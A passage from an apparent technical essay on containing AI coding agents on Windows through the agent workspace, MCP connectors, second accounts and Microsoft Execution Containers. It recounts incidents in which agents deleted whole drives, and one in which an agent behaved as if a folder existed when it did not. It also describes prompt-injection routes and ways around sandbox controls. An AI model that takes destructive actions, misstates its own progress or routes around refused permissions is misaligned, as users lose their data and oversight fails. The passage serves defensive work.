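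Isolation is the strongest of the four controls because it works even if nobody recognises the attack. If someone exploits the image server from the earlier example, the injected command runs under the agent account and can't open Dana's `.ssh` folder or read her clipboard. Isolation directly addresses the lack of containment, and it limits the damage from command injection and unreviewed servers.

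However, internet access is a serious gap. If Dana has shared her Pictures folder, the injected command can upload everything in it, and the documentation describes no way to restrict a server to particular sites. Isolation also doesn't stop harmful requests that fall within a server's normal function. For example, a contained database server will still return the customer list if the agent requests it.

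The container isolates only the MCP server. An agent running under a user's account keeps all of that user's rights, even when it calls a contained server. If a poisoned tool description causes the model to call another tool, that tool may run outside the container.

### Agent connectors and the preview

For the November 2025 public preview, Microsoft renamed the servers in its registry "agent connectors" and announced two of its own, one for File Explorer and one for System Settings. By March 2026, Origin counted eleven servers that came with Windows, including ones for launching apps, arranging windows and using the Magnifier.

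In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to file an expense report. Copilot finds the receipts on the PC through the File Explorer connector, extracts the amounts and submits the report. According to Microsoft's overview of the registry, GitHub Copilot's agent mode in Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code can also use servers registered with Windows.

The preview began rolling out gradually to testers on 5 December 2025 (Microsoft, *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7344*, 2025). The preview depends on the same "Experimental agentic features" switch as the agent workspace, and registered connectors run in a contained environment by default.

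To qualify for containment, a local server must be an `.exe` file. This excludes many servers in their usual form, because developers often write them in JavaScript or Python and run them through an interpreter. The server also needs package identity, which an app gets from MSIX, the Windows package format. An app that uses another installer can get it from a small MSIX package that points to the program's existing location. The manifest must give the server's name, version, author and tool list, among other details.

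Other servers get different treatment depending on how they reach the agent:

| Server | In the Windows registry? | Contained by Windows? |
|---|---|---|
| Local server with package identity | Yes | Yes |
| MCP bundle, installed on its own | Only if the user reduces protections | No |
| Remote server | Yes, after manual registration | No, it runs on another machine |
| Local server in an agent's own configuration file | No | No |

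MCP bundles are a format for packaging MCP servers and are not specific to Windows. In November 2025 Microsoft presented bundles and MSIX packages as two ways to package a connector. According to the documentation, however, bundles can't run in the agent's session, and agents can find them through the registry only if the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting Microsoft intends for testing.

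A developer adds a remote server with the command `odr.exe mcp add --uri` followed by the server's address. One such entry in Origin's listing contains little more than a web address, with no publisher, package or tool list. The signing and fixed-tool requirements therefore seem to have no effect here, although the proxy still mediates the calls. Windows allows remote connectors by default, but an administrator can block them.

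Administrators can also set a minimum security level for connectors. The most permissive level, "Bypass", is meant for groups such as developers testing their own servers. Origin found that it skips the remaining checks only for servers without an MSIX registration, so properly packaged servers stay contained. Hosts are also supposed to have a package identity, but the preview didn't check for one. Microsoft's guide for host developers says Windows will enforce this requirement only in the stable release. Until then, the proxy may have to identify an agent from weaker evidence, such as the product name in its program file.

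Microsoft does not appear to have announced that stable release by late 2026. In April it still listed the administrator policies for connectors as applying only to Insider builds, and in June its containment documentation still carried the standard pre-release warning. When Microsoft described its security platform for agents that month, it focused on Microsoft Execution Containers and did not mention MCP or agent connectors.

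### Servers that an agent starts itself

A coding agent can use MCP without the Windows registry by keeping its own list of servers in a configuration file, with the command that starts each one. When the agent needs a server, it runs the command, as the protocol's stdio method prescribes. The command is often `npx`, which downloads a package from npm if necessary and runs it.

Windows does not contain a server that the agent launches directly. Microsoft's overview of server registration promises containment only for servers "accessed through the Windows on-device agent registry", and Origin confirms that developers did not have to register. `odr.exe` is the component that launches a server under the agent account, and it is not involved here. If Dana started the agent in her terminal, the server therefore runs as Dana in her own session.

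A package identity is not enough by itself to ensure that an MCP server runs in a contained session. For example, the MCP server for WinGet, the Windows package manager, belongs to a packaged Microsoft app, but Microsoft tells developers to connect it to Visual Studio Code by entering the path of its `.exe` file in `mcp.json`. The entry specifies stdio and does not use `odr.exe`. The documentation's statement that packaged apps "will always run in a contained session in this preview" appears in a passage about connectors that agents reach through the registry.

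None of the four controls therefore applies in Dana's case. Windows shows no consent prompt when the server starts, doesn't compare its tools with a manifest and doesn't record its calls in the registry's logs. The agent may ask for approval itself, but Windows doesn't require it. A policy that disables agent connectors presumably doesn't affect the server either, since it isn't an agent connector.

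Microsoft had narrowed its claim by the time the preview opened. In May 2025 it said a proxy would carry all MCP traffic, but in November it described a proxy for communication with "agent connectors from the Windows on-device registry". The narrower claim is more realistic because a local MCP server is an ordinary program that exchanges lines of text with its parent process, and Windows would have difficulty telling it apart from the many other programs that do the same.

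Dana could still get the protection for some servers. The registry gives a host an ordinary start command, so she should be able to put a registered server's `odr.exe` command into her agent's configuration file, and the server would then run in its container. She would have to do this for each server, and it would work only for servers that their developers had packaged for Windows.

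## Whether the 2025 designs contain a command-line coding agent

An MCP server that a coding agent starts itself runs outside the Windows registry's protection. The same appears to be true of the agent's shell commands. The argument that neither 2025 design contains such an agent goes as follows:

1. A coding agent is dangerous mainly because it runs shell commands with its user's rights.
2. The agent workspace holds only agents built to run in it.
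3. The MCP architecture governs only calls to registered servers, and a shell command is not such a call.
4. So neither design touches an agent that a developer starts in an ordinary terminal.

The conclusion holds for shell commands but is slightly too broad for the agent's other actions. It also does not establish whether a coding agent could have run under a separate account.

### Shell commands and lost files

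User reports support the claim about shell commands. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported losing more than 370 GB of files and another about 700 GB after Codex deleted files far outside the project folder. OpenAI's support staff replied that the team was aware of the problem. Most of the users who described their settings had turned on Full Access, which removes Codex's sandbox, but one reported a deletion under default permissions after an error message about the sandbox.

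Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), described a similar pattern in July, when the company investigated a handful of deletions by a newer model, GPT-5.6. The deletions happened most often with Full Access on and no sandbox. The model tried to redirect `HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. No attacker was involved, and the agent needed no rights beyond the user's own.

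The shell is the right focus for the argument, because it can do almost anything on the PC that Dana can. A coding agent can also do harm by writing insecure code, or by changing a production database through a remote MCP server that Dana has signed in to.

The forum thread also shows why the fifth test, whether the build tools still work, matters for safety. One user turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts, and a day later he lost about 240 GB of data.

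### What each design covers

The claim that the workspace holds only agents built for it is partly an inference. Microsoft calls the setting "a security feature for agents like Copilot Actions" and describes how "agentic apps" request access to folders while running in the workspace. Microsoft's *The secure, open platform for AI and agents* presents the workspace as a place where agents use software "much like humans do". None of this documentation describes a way for the user to start an arbitrary terminal program there.

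However, Microsoft promised in October 2025 to open the workspace's controls to other developers in a private preview. The maker of a coding agent might have been able to build a version for the workspace, so the claim applies only to the products of the time.

The claim about MCP has firmer support because it follows from how a coding agent works. To run `npm test`, the agent starts a shell directly without sending an MCP message, so the Windows proxy has nothing to check.

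The one possible exception is a command-running tool that a developer packages as a registered MCP server. Windows lets a contained server start other programs in the agent's session, so the tool's commands would run under the agent account. Dana would also have to turn off her agent's built-in shell, or the model could still run commands through it. The server would still need access to her repository, which is outside the six known folders.

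The table applies the five tests to each design where it operates, and then to a coding agent that Dana starts in her terminal.

| Test | Agent inside the workspace | Contained MCP server | Coding agent in a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds shell commands and child processes | Yes, under the agent account | Yes, if the server starts them | No |
| Limits writes | Partly; access to the known folders covers all six | Partly; shared folders are open | No |
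| Limits reads, credentials included | Mostly; `.ssh` and `AppData` are closed by default | Mostly, in the same way | No |
| Limits the network | No limit described | No | No |
| Build tools still work | Only those installed for all users or for the agent itself | Only those the server can reach | Yes |

The agent in the terminal passes only the fifth test, because neither design changes anything for it. An agent inside the workspace does much better on the first three, but it couldn't do the standard task without further permissions. The repository, the build tools and `web.config` are in parts of Dana's profile that the agent can't access by default.

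### Running a coding agent under a second account

The best counterargument is that a separate account is a real boundary, and it contains shell commands just as well as clicks. If Dana's agent ran under its own account, every shell and install script it started would run under that account too, and none of them could open her SSH keys. On this view, Microsoft already had the right mechanism in 2025 and only needed to let coding agents use it.

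OpenAI built something close to this for Codex. In the design Wiesen describes, setup creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. He needed separate accounts mainly because Windows Firewall can block traffic from a particular account but can't single out the commands that Codex starts.

The agent program still runs as the user. To run a command, it starts a helper under one of the sandbox accounts, and the helper starts the command with a restricted token. Windows then allows a write only if both the account and at least one identity on a short list in the token have permission. Codex creates one of these identities for its sandbox, so it can give that identity write access to the project folder without giving it access to anything else.

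Dana could also create an ordinary second account, called `agent`, and run her coding agent under it. The standard task shows how much work this would take.

The new account can't read the build tools in `C:\Users\dana\AppData\Roaming\npm`. Even once it can, typing a tool's name may not work, because part of the list of folders Windows searches for commands is specific to each user. Wiesen also ran into the access problem and gave the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile and to system folders such as `C:\Program Files`. This helps the tools work, but it removes much of the protection a second account offers for private files.

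Dana can be more selective. Three commands in PowerShell would cover the files in the standard task:

```powershell
icacls C:\Users\dana\source\repos\website /grant "agent:(OI)(CI)M"
icacls C:\Users\dana\AppData\Roaming\npm /grant "agent:(OI)(CI)RX"
icacls C:\Users\dana\deploy\production\web.config /grant "agent:R"
```

The agent can now change the repository, run the build tools, and read the server configuration without changing it. Dana grants no access to `.ssh`, so the agent can't read her keys. Windows normally lets an account open a file by its full path even if the account can't open the parent folders, but a tool that inspects each parent folder may still fail. For that case, OpenAI's *Windows*, the guide to running Codex on that system, gives a command that adds read access to one more folder for the current session.

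A second account also solves the problem with npm's cache, because npm can store downloads in the agent's own profile instead of writing to Dana's.

The first command changes the ACLs on the repository and the files inside it, which Wiesen warns can be slow in some projects. It also gives the agent access to `.git`, where Git keeps scripts. If Dana blocks writes to that folder, as Codex does, she will have to make the commits herself.

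Git for Windows usually keeps the sign-in for a code-hosting service in Windows Credential Manager, which stores credentials separately for each Windows account, so the agent can't push code as Dana. The standard task doesn't require pushing code. If she later wants the agent to push, she can give it an access token limited to one repository.

Sharing her SSH key would be a worse solution, because OpenSSH on Windows rejects a private key that too many accounts can read. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes complaints from February 2026 that Codex had broken users' own SSH access in this way by giving its sandbox accounts access to everything under `C:\Users`. Some users also found that the permissions remained after they uninstalled Codex.

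Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another account. Its developers added this check because any signed-in user can create a folder on `C:\` by default. An attacker could put a malicious `.git` folder there and compromise the account of someone who merely opened the location in a terminal. Atlassian's *Git command returns fatal error* dates the change to version 2.35.2.

Dana owns the website's repository, so Git commands that the agent runs there will fail with the message "detected dubious ownership". On Windows, this message used to identify the two accounts only by their long security identifiers, and Krecker (2023), in *Replace SID with domain/username on Windows*, proposed showing their names instead. The remedy is to run this command under the agent's account:

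```powershell
git config --global --add safe.directory C:/Users/dana/source/repos/website
```

This exception is fairly safe, since it only lets the agent's Git work in Dana's repository. If the agent downloads another repository, the agent's account owns it, and Dana's Git will not work there unless she adds an exception too. Her exception would be riskier, because her Git would then use settings that the agent could have changed, including settings that start other programs with her rights.

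A firewall rule can cut the `agent` account off from the internet, but the standard task requires downloads from npm. Codex's two accounts only allow network access to be turned on or off, because the firewall rules block one account and leave the other alone. Creating the accounts and rules requires administrator rights. According to OpenAI, some companies block this setup, and others let Codex create the accounts but deny them the type of sign-in they need to run commands.

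Running an agent under a second account doesn't automatically give it a second session. If Dana starts the agent with `runas`, the Windows command for running a program as another user, it stays in her session and can probably still read her clipboard. The agent workspace would have given it a separate session.

Account separation can therefore work for a coding agent. With some preparation, Dana could complete the standard task and keep her keys out of the agent's reach. But she would be building the containment herself from older parts of Windows, and the 2025 preview offered no documented way to run her terminal agent in the workspace instead.

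### Connectors, browsers and scripts

Some agents are hard to classify as either terminal or desktop agents. Suppose Dana's coding agent looks for a design document in the Documents folder using the File Explorer connector, which Microsoft describes as a set of tools to access and modify files. Windows asks for her consent, and she refuses.

Dana's refusal doesn't affect the agent's shell. If the connector returns an error, the model may try the PowerShell command `Get-Content` instead, and the agent will run it as Dana. This can happen without a malicious instruction, because coding agents ordinarily try another method after an error.

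Dana's agent might test the website by opening a browser through a testing tool, clicking through the pages and taking screenshots. This makes it look more like Copilot Actions, but the tool and the browser both run as Dana in her session, because the agent starts the tool from its shell and the tool starts the browser. Testing tools usually open a browser with an empty profile, so the test doesn't use her saved sign-ins. Neither 2025 design would stop the agent from using her ordinary browser profile instead.

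In the opposite case, a desktop agent writes a script and runs it. For example, Copilot Actions might use a PowerShell script to rename a thousand photos because that is faster than clicking. The script runs under the agent account because the agent started it in the workspace. It can't read `.ssh`, but it can delete every photo in Pictures if the agent has access to that folder. So the workspace does contain shell commands, as long as they start inside it.

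In all three cases, containment depends on the account and session in which a process starts, regardless of whether the agent mostly writes code or mostly clicks. Copilot Actions could in principle open a terminal in the workspace and start a coding agent there, and that agent would be contained too. However, the coding agent would have to be installed for all users or specifically for Copilot Actions, and many developers install such agents only in their own profiles.

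### How Microsoft divides the cases

Microsoft's 2026 advice is largely consistent with the argument. Its developer page lists "User-directed coding agent" as a separate case, with GitHub Copilot as the example. The agent runs in the user's session, while its tool calls and code execution "can run inside containers". Windows can tag the processes the agent starts so that administrators can distinguish its actions from the developer's. The developer can still confirm sensitive steps.

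This division gives the agent direct access to the developer's files and tools and restricts the code it runs. It resembles the Codex design, in which the main program runs under the user's account and only the commands run in the sandbox. Because the agent program keeps the user's rights, containment depends on the agent sending every risky command to a container.

In June 2026, Microsoft made a similar distinction between two kinds of isolation in MXC. It called process isolation, which limits code within the user's own environment, "ideal for use cases like coding agents" because developers need quick responses. It recommended session isolation, which uses a separate account, for agents that run many long-lived processes or need their own desktop.

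Microsoft doesn't apply the division strictly. On the developer page, it also recommends running "tools, code, and agent loops" in the right container, with options from process isolation to a separate session. A developer could therefore put the whole coding agent under another account, as the objection suggests. The page shows that Microsoft came to treat a coding agent's commands as needing their own containment. It isn't an admission that the earlier designs failed, because it describes what Microsoft wants developers to build in 2026.

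### What the designs would have changed in real cases

The best-documented loss on a Windows PC happened on 15 June 2026. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the user's report on Cursor's forum, reconstructs the events from a backup of the editor's own records. The move succeeded. The agent then decided to remove the empty folder left on the desktop, and ran a command of this form:

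```text
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\<user>\Desktop\<folder>\""
```

The command `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Here the nested quotation marks were escaped incorrectly, and Windows began deleting from the root of the C: drive. Command Prompt doesn't use backslashes to escape quotation marks, so it probably read the stray backslash as the drive's root. The user lost about 200 GB and had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's staff replied that the behaviour matched a known problem.

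Cursor is an editor, not a command-line agent, but here too the dangerous step was a shell command run with the user's rights. The editor's approval system also did not stop it. One step earlier, the user had approved a deletion that the agent made with Cursor's file tool, but the shell command needed no approval because the user had allowed the agent to run commands automatically.

The MCP architecture would have made no difference, since the agent didn't call an MCP server. If the agent had run inside the workspace, the command would have used the agent account's rights, and Windows would have blocked it from deleting `AppData` or most of the rest of the user's profile.

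It is less clear whether the six known folders would have survived. The agent needed access to the Desktop for this task, and Windows grants access to all six together. They might still have survived because `rmdir` finds folders by listing the contents of their parent folders, and the agent account might not have been able to list the user's profile folder. However, a mistaken command aimed directly at Documents would have emptied it.

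A separate account would probably have protected a second drive less. In November 2025 Google's Antigravity, another code editor with an agent, ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while trying to clear a project's cache. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), the command deleted the whole D: drive, and the user recovered little of it. By default, Windows lets every signed-in account change files on a newly formatted second drive, so an agent account could have run the same command with much the same result.

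Codex's double check on writes should stop this command, because the token's list doesn't include the group of all signed-in users. The list does include the Everyone group, which is why OpenAI warns that the sandbox can't fully protect folders that Everyone has permission to write to.

None of these designs would have helped much in a July 2025 incident with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A product manager was using it to reorganise files, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. The AI Incident Database records that the agent carried on as if it had created a new folder when it hadn't, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. The agent needed write access to those files to do the job, so only a backup would have saved them.

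## Process containers: limits on the code an agent runs

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) contain the shell commands a coding agent runs, which neither of the 2025 designs covered. MXC is an open-source layer that starts a program under a declared policy on files, network access and the user interface. After the June 2026 preview, Microsoft made MXC generally available with version 1.0 on 7 October and released a patch ten days later.

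MXC uses one policy format for several kinds of container, including separate sessions and virtual machines. The default on Windows is the process container, which confines a program and everything it starts but leaves them in the user's session and under the user's account. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project, quotes a developer who called MXC "a container security policy orchestration layer". The description fits because MXC has few barriers of its own and mostly translates a policy into barriers that the operating system already provides.

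### A policy outside the agent's control

A developer or administrator writes the policy before the agent's code runs, and Windows enforces it from then on. *Microsoft Execution Containers* stresses that the contained code has no control over the policy, so it can't grant itself more access.

Suppose a planted instruction leads the model to request a command that reads Dana's SSH key, supposedly because the website can't be finished without it. The agent program passes the command to MXC with its usual policy. The model doesn't choose that policy, so it makes no difference how persuasive the planted text was.

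Dana's protection depends on what the developer puts in the container. Microsoft lists several options: model-generated code, a plugin, a tool, the program that runs the agent's loop, or the entire agent. If only shell commands run in the container, the agent program keeps Dana's rights, and a file-editing tool built into that program can still change `web.config`. To prevent this, the developer would have to run that tool in a container too or add checks to it.

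The policy also has to be stored where the container can't write. If Dana kept it in the website's repository, the agent could edit the policy with one command and run the next under the new rules.

Windows runs an agent in a process container only if the agent's developer has built MXC into it, as GitHub did for Copilot CLI.

### From a policy to a running process

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, followed a launch through the source code of the June preview. Version 1.0 packages some of the steps differently, but the sequence is much the same:

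1. The agent program passes a command and a policy to the MXC software development kit (SDK), a library that version 1.0 offers for Rust, .NET and Node.js.
2. The SDK turns them into a configuration in JSON, a common text format for structured data. In the preview it then started a separate program, `wxc-exec.exe`. In version 1.0 it can do the work inside the agent program, and `wxc-exec.exe` remains for testing.
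3. MXC reads from the configuration which kind of container to use and selects the matching backend, the code that sets up that kind.
4. The backend translates the policy into Windows settings and creates the process in a suspended state, before it has run a single instruction.
5. The backend attaches the remaining limits and lets the process run. When the process ends, the agent program receives its output and exit code.

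Without the suspended start, a fast program could act before all the limits were in place.

The new process also gets a fresh set of environment variables. Developers often keep cloud passwords and access tokens in these variables, and a shell started in the usual way inherits them. The contained command doesn't inherit a token that Dana set in her terminal, but it might receive a variable she saved permanently in her Windows settings, because Windows builds the new environment from those settings.

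The process container is built on AppContainer, a sandbox that Windows has long used for apps from the Microsoft Store. Each AppContainer has its own security identifier. When a process inside it tries to open a file, Windows checks the file's ACL twice, once for the user's account and once for the container's identity, and allows only what both checks permit. The ACL on Dana's SSH key lists Dana but not the container, so the second check fails. Her agent's commands can therefore have fewer rights than she has without running under a second account. OpenAI's sandbox for Codex uses a similar double check, but only for writes.

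Child processes receive the same container identity as their parent, so an install script from a downloaded package is subject to the same two checks as the shell.

With MXC, someone still has to work out what a build needs and write it into the policy. That difficulty led Wiesen to reject AppContainer for Codex.

A process container shares Dana's session, so MXC has to limit access to her desktop separately. It does this with a job object, a group of processes that Windows can restrict together. According to Holmwood, the job object can stop a process from reading the clipboard, sending keystrokes to other windows or switching desktops, and MXC applies such limits unless the policy lifts them. By default, therefore, a contained command can't read a password that Dana has just copied to the clipboard.

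MXC can also cut a process off from the part of the Windows kernel that handles graphics. This causes problems even for some tools that never open a window. *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, a guide for Crabbox, which runs project commands in isolation, warns that Windows PowerShell won't work without graphics access. An agent that uses PowerShell as its shell therefore needs a policy that allows this access, although the developer can still block the clipboard.

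### Windows versions and the fallback

The process container requires Windows 11 version 24H2 (build 26100) or later. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not guarantee the container's behavior on older builds.

Even on a supported build, MXC may enforce the file rules in different ways. Holmwood found three methods in the preview, which MXC tried in order of strength:

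| Method | How it enforces the file rules | Changes ACLs on the user's files? |
|---|---|---|
| New Windows call | Windows builds the whole container from one compiled policy | No |
| Brokered File System | A Windows component checks each file request against a list | No |
| ACL entries | MXC adds entries for the container to the files themselves | Yes, until the run ends |

The first method depends on a new function, `Experimental_CreateProcessInSandbox`. Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox* describes it as the sandboxed equivalent of `CreateProcess`, the Windows function for starting a program, and warns that it may change. Standard builds of the preview left out the second method, so a machine without the new function fell back to the third.

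Editing ACLs is a clumsy way to set up a temporary container because MXC has to undo every entry, even after a crash. The preview therefore kept a record of its changes and removed any leftovers the next time it started. Crabbox keeps this method off by default and advises against it on shared machines. In July 2026, Crabbox reported that the new function appeared to be supported on standard Windows 11 images on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but failed when MXC tried to use it because the necessary features were switched off. Version 1.0 still falls back to temporary ACL entries on machines without the new function.

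### The file rules

A policy has separate lists for read-write, read-only and denied paths. A contained process can't open a file in Dana's profile unless the policy lists the file or a folder above it as read-write or read-only. Windows makes some exceptions outside the profile. For instance, every AppContainer can by default read and run most files in `C:\Windows` and `C:\Program Files`.

Read-only access includes the right to run programs, so it suits build tools. Read-write access adds the rights to change and delete files. A rule for a folder applies to everything inside it, and a denied path blocks access to part of a folder that another rule allows.

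None of these rights includes changing an ACL. Ordinary restrictions are weaker because any process running as Dana, who owns the files, could undo them. A command in the container also runs as Dana, but it should fail if it tries to add its container to the ACL on her SSH key.

### The network rules

The policy sets a default for outgoing connections ("egress" in MXC). If the default is to deny, a contained process can connect only to destinations that a rule allows. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, whatever their order. Dana could allow the range of addresses her company uses and still deny the address of its payroll server.

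On Windows, these rules accept only numeric addresses, such as `203.0.113.10`, and ranges of them, not names such as `registry.npmjs.org`. This limit is natural for a filter that works on network connections, because a program looks up the name first and then connects to the numeric address.

The Windows Filtering Platform, which Windows Firewall is also built on, enforces MXC's network rules. MXC can tie these rules to the container's identity, so they also cover child processes, which a firewall rule for `codex.exe` would have missed. A program also can't escape them by ignoring an environment variable.

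Much of this was missing in June. In the introduction to the preview's code, Microsoft listed which features did not yet work on Windows:

| Rule on Windows | June preview | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only and read-write paths | Yes | Yes |
| Denied paths | No | Yes |
| Allow or block outgoing connections | No | Yes |
| Rules for particular destinations | No | Yes, by numeric address |
| Connection through a proxy | Yes | Yes |

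Holmwood found functions in the code that created firewall rules for a particular container, which doesn't quite match this list. Microsoft had apparently written part of the network filter before it was ready to support the feature.

### A policy for the website

The following example uses the Node.js SDK to install the packages for the standard task under a version 1.0 policy. It assumes the agent starts in the repository folder.

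```typescript
import { run } from '@microsoft/mxc-sdk/v1';

const result = await run({
  command: 'cmd.exe /d /c npm install --cache C:\\Users\\dana\\agent-cache',
  filesystem: {
    readwritePaths: [
      'C:\\Users\\dana\\source\\repos\\website',
      'C:\\Users\\dana\\agent-cache',
    ],
    readonlyPaths: [
      'C:\\Program Files\\nodejs',
      'C:\\Users\\dana\\AppData\\Roaming\\npm',
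      'C:\\Users\\dana\\deploy\\production\\web.config',
    ],
    deniedPaths: [
      'C:\\Users\\dana\\source\\repos\\website\\.git\\hooks',
    ],
  },
  network: { egress: { default: 'deny' } },
  timeoutMs: 600_000,
});
```

The double backslashes are how this programming language writes a single one. The time limit is ten minutes.

The policy lists what the agent may open, so any folder Dana leaves out, such as `C:\Users\dana\.ssh`, stays closed. She could instead have opened her whole profile for reading and denied the `.ssh` folder. That would make the build easier to set up, but she would have to remember to deny every other place where programs keep secrets, such as browser data and the settings of cloud tools.

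The separate cache folder gives the agent's npm a place to store downloads and keeps them apart from the ones Dana's own npm uses.

The denied path protects the scripts that Git runs later, but not Git's settings file, which is in the folder above and can also name programs for Git to run. Denying access to that file would break Git inside the container, because Git has to read it. Listing the file as read-only may not help either. When MXC falls back to ACL entries, Windows adds up the rights from all the allow entries, so the repository's read-write access would still apply to the file.

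### Four attempts under the policy

First, the agent edits the home page by running a command that writes to `index.html` in the repository. The write succeeds because Dana's account and the container are both allowed to change the file. The agent could also delete the page, or every other file in the repository outside the denied folder, so Dana needs a backup or a copy on a code-hosting service to recover them.

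Next, the agent reads `web.config` to see how the site is deployed, which works because the file is on the read-only list. When the agent then tries to fix a setting in the file, the command fails with an access error. If the agent tries again with a Python script, the script also fails because it runs inside the same container.

Letting the agent read `web.config` carries some risk, because files of this kind sometimes contain a database password and the agent can include anything it reads in its next request to the model. The policy follows the task as Microsoft described it, but a careful developer would give the agent a copy of the file without the password.

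The third attempt comes from a malicious package whose install script tries to read `C:\Users\dana\.ssh\id_ed25519`. Windows refuses because the file's ACL includes Dana's account but not the container's identity. Dana doesn't have to notice the script or approve anything. The script should also fail if it looks for the key in a backup folder directly under `C:\`, which an agent account in the 2025 workspace could probably have opened.

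Finally, npm tries to download a package. The example denies all outgoing connections, so npm can't reach the registry and the installation fails. The policy needs an exception for the registry, but a numeric rule doesn't provide a good one.

### Downloads through a proxy

The npm registry runs behind a content delivery network, a worldwide set of servers shared by many websites. The registry's name can lead to different addresses on different days. If Dana allows only today's address, her build may fail next week for no obvious reason. If she allows the network's whole address range, she also allows connections to every other site behind it, and an attacker could run one of them.

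A proxy solves this by checking names. It's a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, and Dana would run it on her PC, outside the container. The policy lets the container connect only to the proxy. When npm needs a package, it sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy checks the name against its own list, looks up the current address and makes the connection.

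Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, published an example of this for the preview. Its configuration runs all of Claude Code in a process container and sends the traffic to a proxy with the setting `"proxy": { "localhost": 54321 }`. The proxy therefore also has to allow traffic to the service that runs the model, which isn't necessary when only the commands run in the container, because the agent program can then contact the model directly.

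Holmwood found that the preview's proxy on Windows filtered only programs that followed the proxy settings, so a program could bypass it by opening a direct connection. Varlock's configuration also gave the container the general permission for internet access. In version 1.0, a default of deny should prevent this bypass, because the Windows Filtering Platform blocks direct connections whether or not the program follows the proxy settings.

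Even a strict proxy leaves the npm registry reachable. Anyone with an account can publish packages there, so a malicious install script could include an attacker's login and use it to publish Dana's source code as a package. To prevent this, the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, allow downloads and refuse uploads. That is possible if programs in the container trust a certificate from the proxy, but it complicates the setup.

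Dana could instead split the installation into two steps. The command `npm install --ignore-scripts` downloads packages without running their install scripts, so it can run with access to the registry. Then `npm rebuild` runs the scripts under a policy that denies all connections. Some packages will fail because their scripts download more files. The agent program would also have to choose between the two policies by a fixed rule, because if the model could choose, a planted instruction could cause it to select the one with network access.

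A container also can't determine what a signed-in program should be allowed to do on another machine. CodeReport Global gives the example of a GitHub or cloud account. If Dana passes a deployment token into the container and allows connections to the server's address, the agent can change the live site without touching `web.config`.

### Finding the paths a build needs

The example policy is short because the files are listed in the standard task. A real build may read from dozens of folders, and its developers rarely know them all. Starting with a strict policy and adding missing paths after each failure is slow, because a build usually stops at the first file it can't open, so each run may reveal only one missing path.

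MXC's audit mode can write a process container policy for Dana. When she starts her build with `wxc-exec.exe --audit`, MXC records what the build touches and generates the policy from that. MXC turns the sandbox off for that run so that the build can finish, which means a single run can reveal all the paths this build uses. One developer quoted in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* welcomed the mode as a replacement for repeated runs of `strace`, a Linux tool that lists a program's requests to the operating system.

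With the sandbox off, the build has all of Dana's rights. Microsoft warns developers never to use audit mode on untrusted code. That warning can cover even an ordinary npm installation, which may run scripts from hundreds of packages by people Dana doesn't know. A malicious script can steal her SSH key while MXC is still generating the policy that would have blocked it. It is safer to trace the build on a spare virtual machine without any keys, and then adapt the paths in the policy.

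A traced policy can also be too broad, because the trace records what a program opened, which may be more than it needed. When npm starts, it reads the settings file `.npmrc` in the user's profile, which may contain a token for publishing packages. A policy based on the trace would let every later command read the token, including those unrelated to npm. Dana could leave the file out of the policy and see whether the build still works.

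Write access deserves even more attention. If npm updates one of Dana's build tools during the traced run, the generated policy might give the container write access to `C:\Users\dana\AppData\Roaming\npm`. A malicious script could later replace a tool in that folder, and the replacement would run with all of Dana's rights the next time she used the tool herself.

A policy can also be too strict, which is less dangerous but more annoying. A trace covers only one run, so a policy made from an ordinary build may not work for the test suite or a release.

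As another shortcut, the preview's SDK had one helper function that proposed read-only paths for the developer's tools and another that proposed folders for temporary files. Microsoft admitted in June that some of the policies the SDK generated were too permissive. Crabbox is stricter, giving the container only read-write access to the project and read-only access to the Windows and `Program Files` folders by default. The user has to add anything else by hand, including tools in their own profile, like Dana's. That seems to me the better default, because Dana will notice the error from a missing path but would get no sign of an unnecessary one.

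### The process container on the five tests

These results assume that the agent runs its commands through MXC and that the container holds, which Microsoft did not promise during the preview.

| Test | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shell commands and child processes | Yes | The agent's other tools need a container too |
| Limits writes | Yes, by file and folder | Dana may later run files that the agent changed |
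| Limits reads, credentials included | Yes | The policy must not open folders that contain secrets |
| Limits the network | Yes | Access by name needs a proxy |
| Build tools still work | Often, after some setup | Someone has to find and list what they need |

The condition on writes is the hardest to remove. The website's `package.json` file contains the commands that `npm test` runs, and the agent may need to edit it. If the agent adds a harmful command, the container keeps that command from doing much when the agent runs the tests. But when Dana runs `npm test` in her own terminal, the command runs with all her rights. She can read the changes first, or run her tests in a process container too.

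On the fifth test, the process container does better than the 2025 workspace because it can use the tools in Dana's profile where they are. It also avoids some of the problems of a second account. For example, Dana owns the agent's files, so Git shouldn't raise ownership errors. But a tool that inspects every folder above its own may still fail, as it may under a second account, and a working policy can break when an update moves a tool's cache. A developer with one stable project may need an afternoon to get the policy right. Someone who starts an agent in a different repository every day will be tempted to allow access to the whole profile, which would let the agent read the SSH keys again.

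## How strong each boundary is: process, session and virtual machine

The process container's results on the five tests depend on code being unable to escape the container. In June 2026, during the preview, Microsoft warned developers in its introduction to the code repository, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently".

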